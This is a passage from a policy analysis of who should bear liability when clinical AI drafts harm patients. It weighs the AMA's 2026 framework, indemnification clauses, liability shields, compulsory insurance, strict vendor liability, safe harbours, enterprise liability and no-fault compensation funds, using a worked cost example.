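On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework for dividing liability, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). The framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patients when much of the development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

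This division fits the economic model, since the developer and the integrator choose x, the physician chooses part of y, and the hospital sets the workload that determines how much review is possible. However, the division is not law, and it comes from an association that represents only one of the three groups.

Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. This is sensible, because if a court makes the vendor pay the full $2.0 million but its contract makes the hospital reimburse it, the vendor again saves nothing by making the fix. Lawmakers should forbid only clauses that move the cost of a vendor's own faults to its customers. A clause that requires the vendor to indemnify the hospital is one of the few ways a hospital can make a vendor take responsibility for its product.

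In November the AMA went further and asked for laws protecting physicians who use an AI product as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants manufacturers and vendors, and possibly health systems that require a tool, to be held responsible, rather than physicians through malpractice claims.

The shield's effect on safety depends on what "as intended" means. If a physician qualifies by clicking "approve", the shield removes a reason to read the draft. Hospitals might care less about review too, because much of their liability depends on a physician's negligence. In the example, losses could rise towards $5.0 million, the total if nobody reviewed anything. Professional pride would stop many physicians from skipping review entirely, but reviewers in the experiments missed many planted errors even without a shield.

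If the intended use includes a proper check, the liability shield mostly restates existing malpractice law. A physician who checked the chart and found no warfarin already has a good defence, though a statute might end her case earlier. The shield should not protect her if she never opened the chart.

A 2024 AMA resolution is a better starting point. It would make developers liable for the software, rather than users who have no control over its content and integrity, but it holds physicians ultimately responsible for upholding the standard of care. A law based on both principles would protect physicians from paying for harm caused by a hidden filter, while leaving them responsible if they skipped an obvious check.

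An advocate for patients would object to the broader shield for another reason. It would remove the defendant whose mistake is easiest to prove and who usually carries insurance, leaving the patient to prove a defect in software she has never seen. This objection would be much weaker if the vendor were strictly liable and insured. Otherwise, the shield would move part of the loss from physicians to patients.

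### Mandatory tools and compulsory insurance

The AMA also wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible when they require physicians to use a particular AI product and its errors injure someone. This makes good economic sense. A physician who is free to choose a tool can weigh the time it saves against the trouble it causes. When a hospital requires the tool, the hospital makes that decision instead, so it should bear the consequences of a bad choice.

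Hospitals could avoid such a rule by making the tool officially optional but setting message quotas that nobody can meet without it. Liability should therefore depend on whether a physician could realistically have refused to use it. The rule should also leave some responsibility with a physician who had time to check a draft but did not.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, because the inner workings of many systems make faults hard to identify. This is reasonable for the model and for updates that affect every customer, but less so for the review of drafts, because a vendor cannot see how quickly a hospital's staff approve drug advice unless the hospital shares its logs.

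Compulsory insurance would deal with insolvency. The bankrupt start-up in the earlier example would need a policy before it could sell its tool, and the injured patient would collect from the insurer. The vendor would also have a reason to make the fix if the insurer could verify it and charged less as a result. The insurer might take $1.0 million off the price of the policy, which would more than cover the $0.8 million cost of the fix. If the insurer charged every AI company the same rate, patients would still be paid, but the vendor would have no reason to improve.

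The AMA would combine insurance with compulsory disclosure of a product's limitations and performance data. Disclosure would help insurers, who need comparable data to set prices and have a stronger interest than most hospitals in insisting on it. The law would also have to forbid policies that exclude bodily injury caused by generative AI, or vendors could meet the insurance requirement with policies that do not cover these injuries to patients.

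Small vendors would rightly complain that premiums favour large companies. But a start-up that cannot afford to insure against the injuries its product causes is relying on patients or hospitals to pay for them. If lawmakers want to encourage new companies, a public subsidy for their premiums would be fairer.

### Strict liability for vendors

A law could make vendors strictly liable for injuries from AI drafts while keeping physicians liable for careless review. The vendor in the example would then make the fix, and no court would have to decide whether the fix was a reasonable alternative design.

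The European Union has come closest to this, although a patient there must still show that the product was defective. Under its rule, a physician's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient. This works very well for compensation, but its effect on incentives depends on how much the vendor later recovers from the hospital. If the vendor pays the full loss and then recovers 60%, it bears only 40%, well below the 80% needed to give it an incentive to make the fix.

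Vendors can object that they would pay for settings they did not choose. Holding vendors liable regardless of the settings hospitals chose would also give hospitals little reason to choose carefully. The law could address this by making the hospital responsible for changes the vendor had not approved. The vendor can test settings before approving them and refuse to offer dangerous ones.

A better objection from vendors is that people also make mistakes. Suppose reviewed AI drafts injure 2,000 patients a year and the same physicians writing alone would injure 3,000. If the vendor pays for every injury from a draft while most injuries from unaided replies go uncompensated, the safer method would look more expensive, and some hospitals would go back to having physicians write alone. Requiring proof of a defect reduces this problem because the vendor no longer pays for every injury, but it also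 brings back some of the arguments over design that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a party that follows specified precautions. It might, for example, cover a physician who opens the medication list before sending advice about a drug. She would know what to do and could use the hospital's log to prove that she had done it. This should reduce defensive behaviour more than a vague promise of protection for proper use.

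The safe harbour could lead everyone to do only what it requires. If it required physicians to tick a box marked "I have reviewed this draft", they would soon tick it without reading the draft. Opening the medication list is harder to fake, but a physician can still open it without looking at it.

A safe harbour for vendors would create the same problem on a larger scale. Senator Lummis's bill would give developers immunity in exchange for documentation. In the example, a vendor could honestly disclose its 10,000 errors, gain immunity and still not spend $0.8 million to halve them. Disclosure would help a hospital that knew how to use it and had enough bargaining power, but a family doctor would only lose a co-defendant to share the liability.

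A vendor's protection from liability would be better based on test results. A trial with planted errors, like the one the FDA or Congress could require for exempt software, would show whether reviewers often miss dangerous errors, and the vendor would repeat it after major updates. A company asking for immunity from lawsuits by its customers' patients should expect to produce some evidence, even if, as vendors would probably object, results vary between hospitals.

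### Enterprise liability and no-fault funds

Enterprise liability would make the hospital responsible for all malpractice in its care, whether or not the physician is an employee. The Clinton administration considered this in 1993 and dropped it after doctors' groups objected. The idea is less radical now that about three quarters of American physicians are employees.

Holding the hospital liable has a considerable advantage for AI drafts. The hospital buys the tool, chooses many of its settings and decides how much time physicians have for messages. If it also pays the $2.0 million, it can compare the fix with careful review and choose the cheaper one. Physicians would have less reason to avoid useful tools, and the hospital could still discipline those who never read their drafts.

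The weakness of enterprise liability is that a small hospital has to accept the product as it is. Hospitals would also argue, with some justification, that it makes them insurers of software companies. They would need the right to recover losses caused by defects from the vendor, but if the contract capped the vendor's liability at one year's fees, that right would be nearly worthless after a serious injury. Enterprise liability therefore works best alongside a law that limits such caps for patient injuries. It does little for a doctor in solo practice, because the doctor is the enterprise and would still be liable.

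A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without anyone having to determine who was careless. The United States has had one for certain vaccine injuries since the 1980s, funded by a tax on each dose. A fund for AI drafts could help patients whose injuries are too small for a lawyer to take the case, which none of the other reforms does well.

The fund's effect on safety would depend on how it raised the money. A flat charge of $2 a draft would cover the $2.0 million in losses, but a vendor that made the fix would still pay $2 a draft. If the charge fell to $1 once a vendor had halved its errors, the fix would save the vendor $1.0 million in charges, and the vendor would make it. The fund would need reliable claims data to set such charges, and a new product might injure people for a year or two before its rate went up.

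Patients might reasonably distrust a fund that replaced their right to sue, because funds often pay less than a jury would and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its prompts and emails. Letting patients choose between the fund and a lawsuit would address these concerns, although the vendors paying for the fund would object to paying twice. The fund should at least have the power to demand the records behind each draft. Without those records, it could pay for the warfarin patient's hospital stay within weeks while the integrator kept withholding medication lists from the model.
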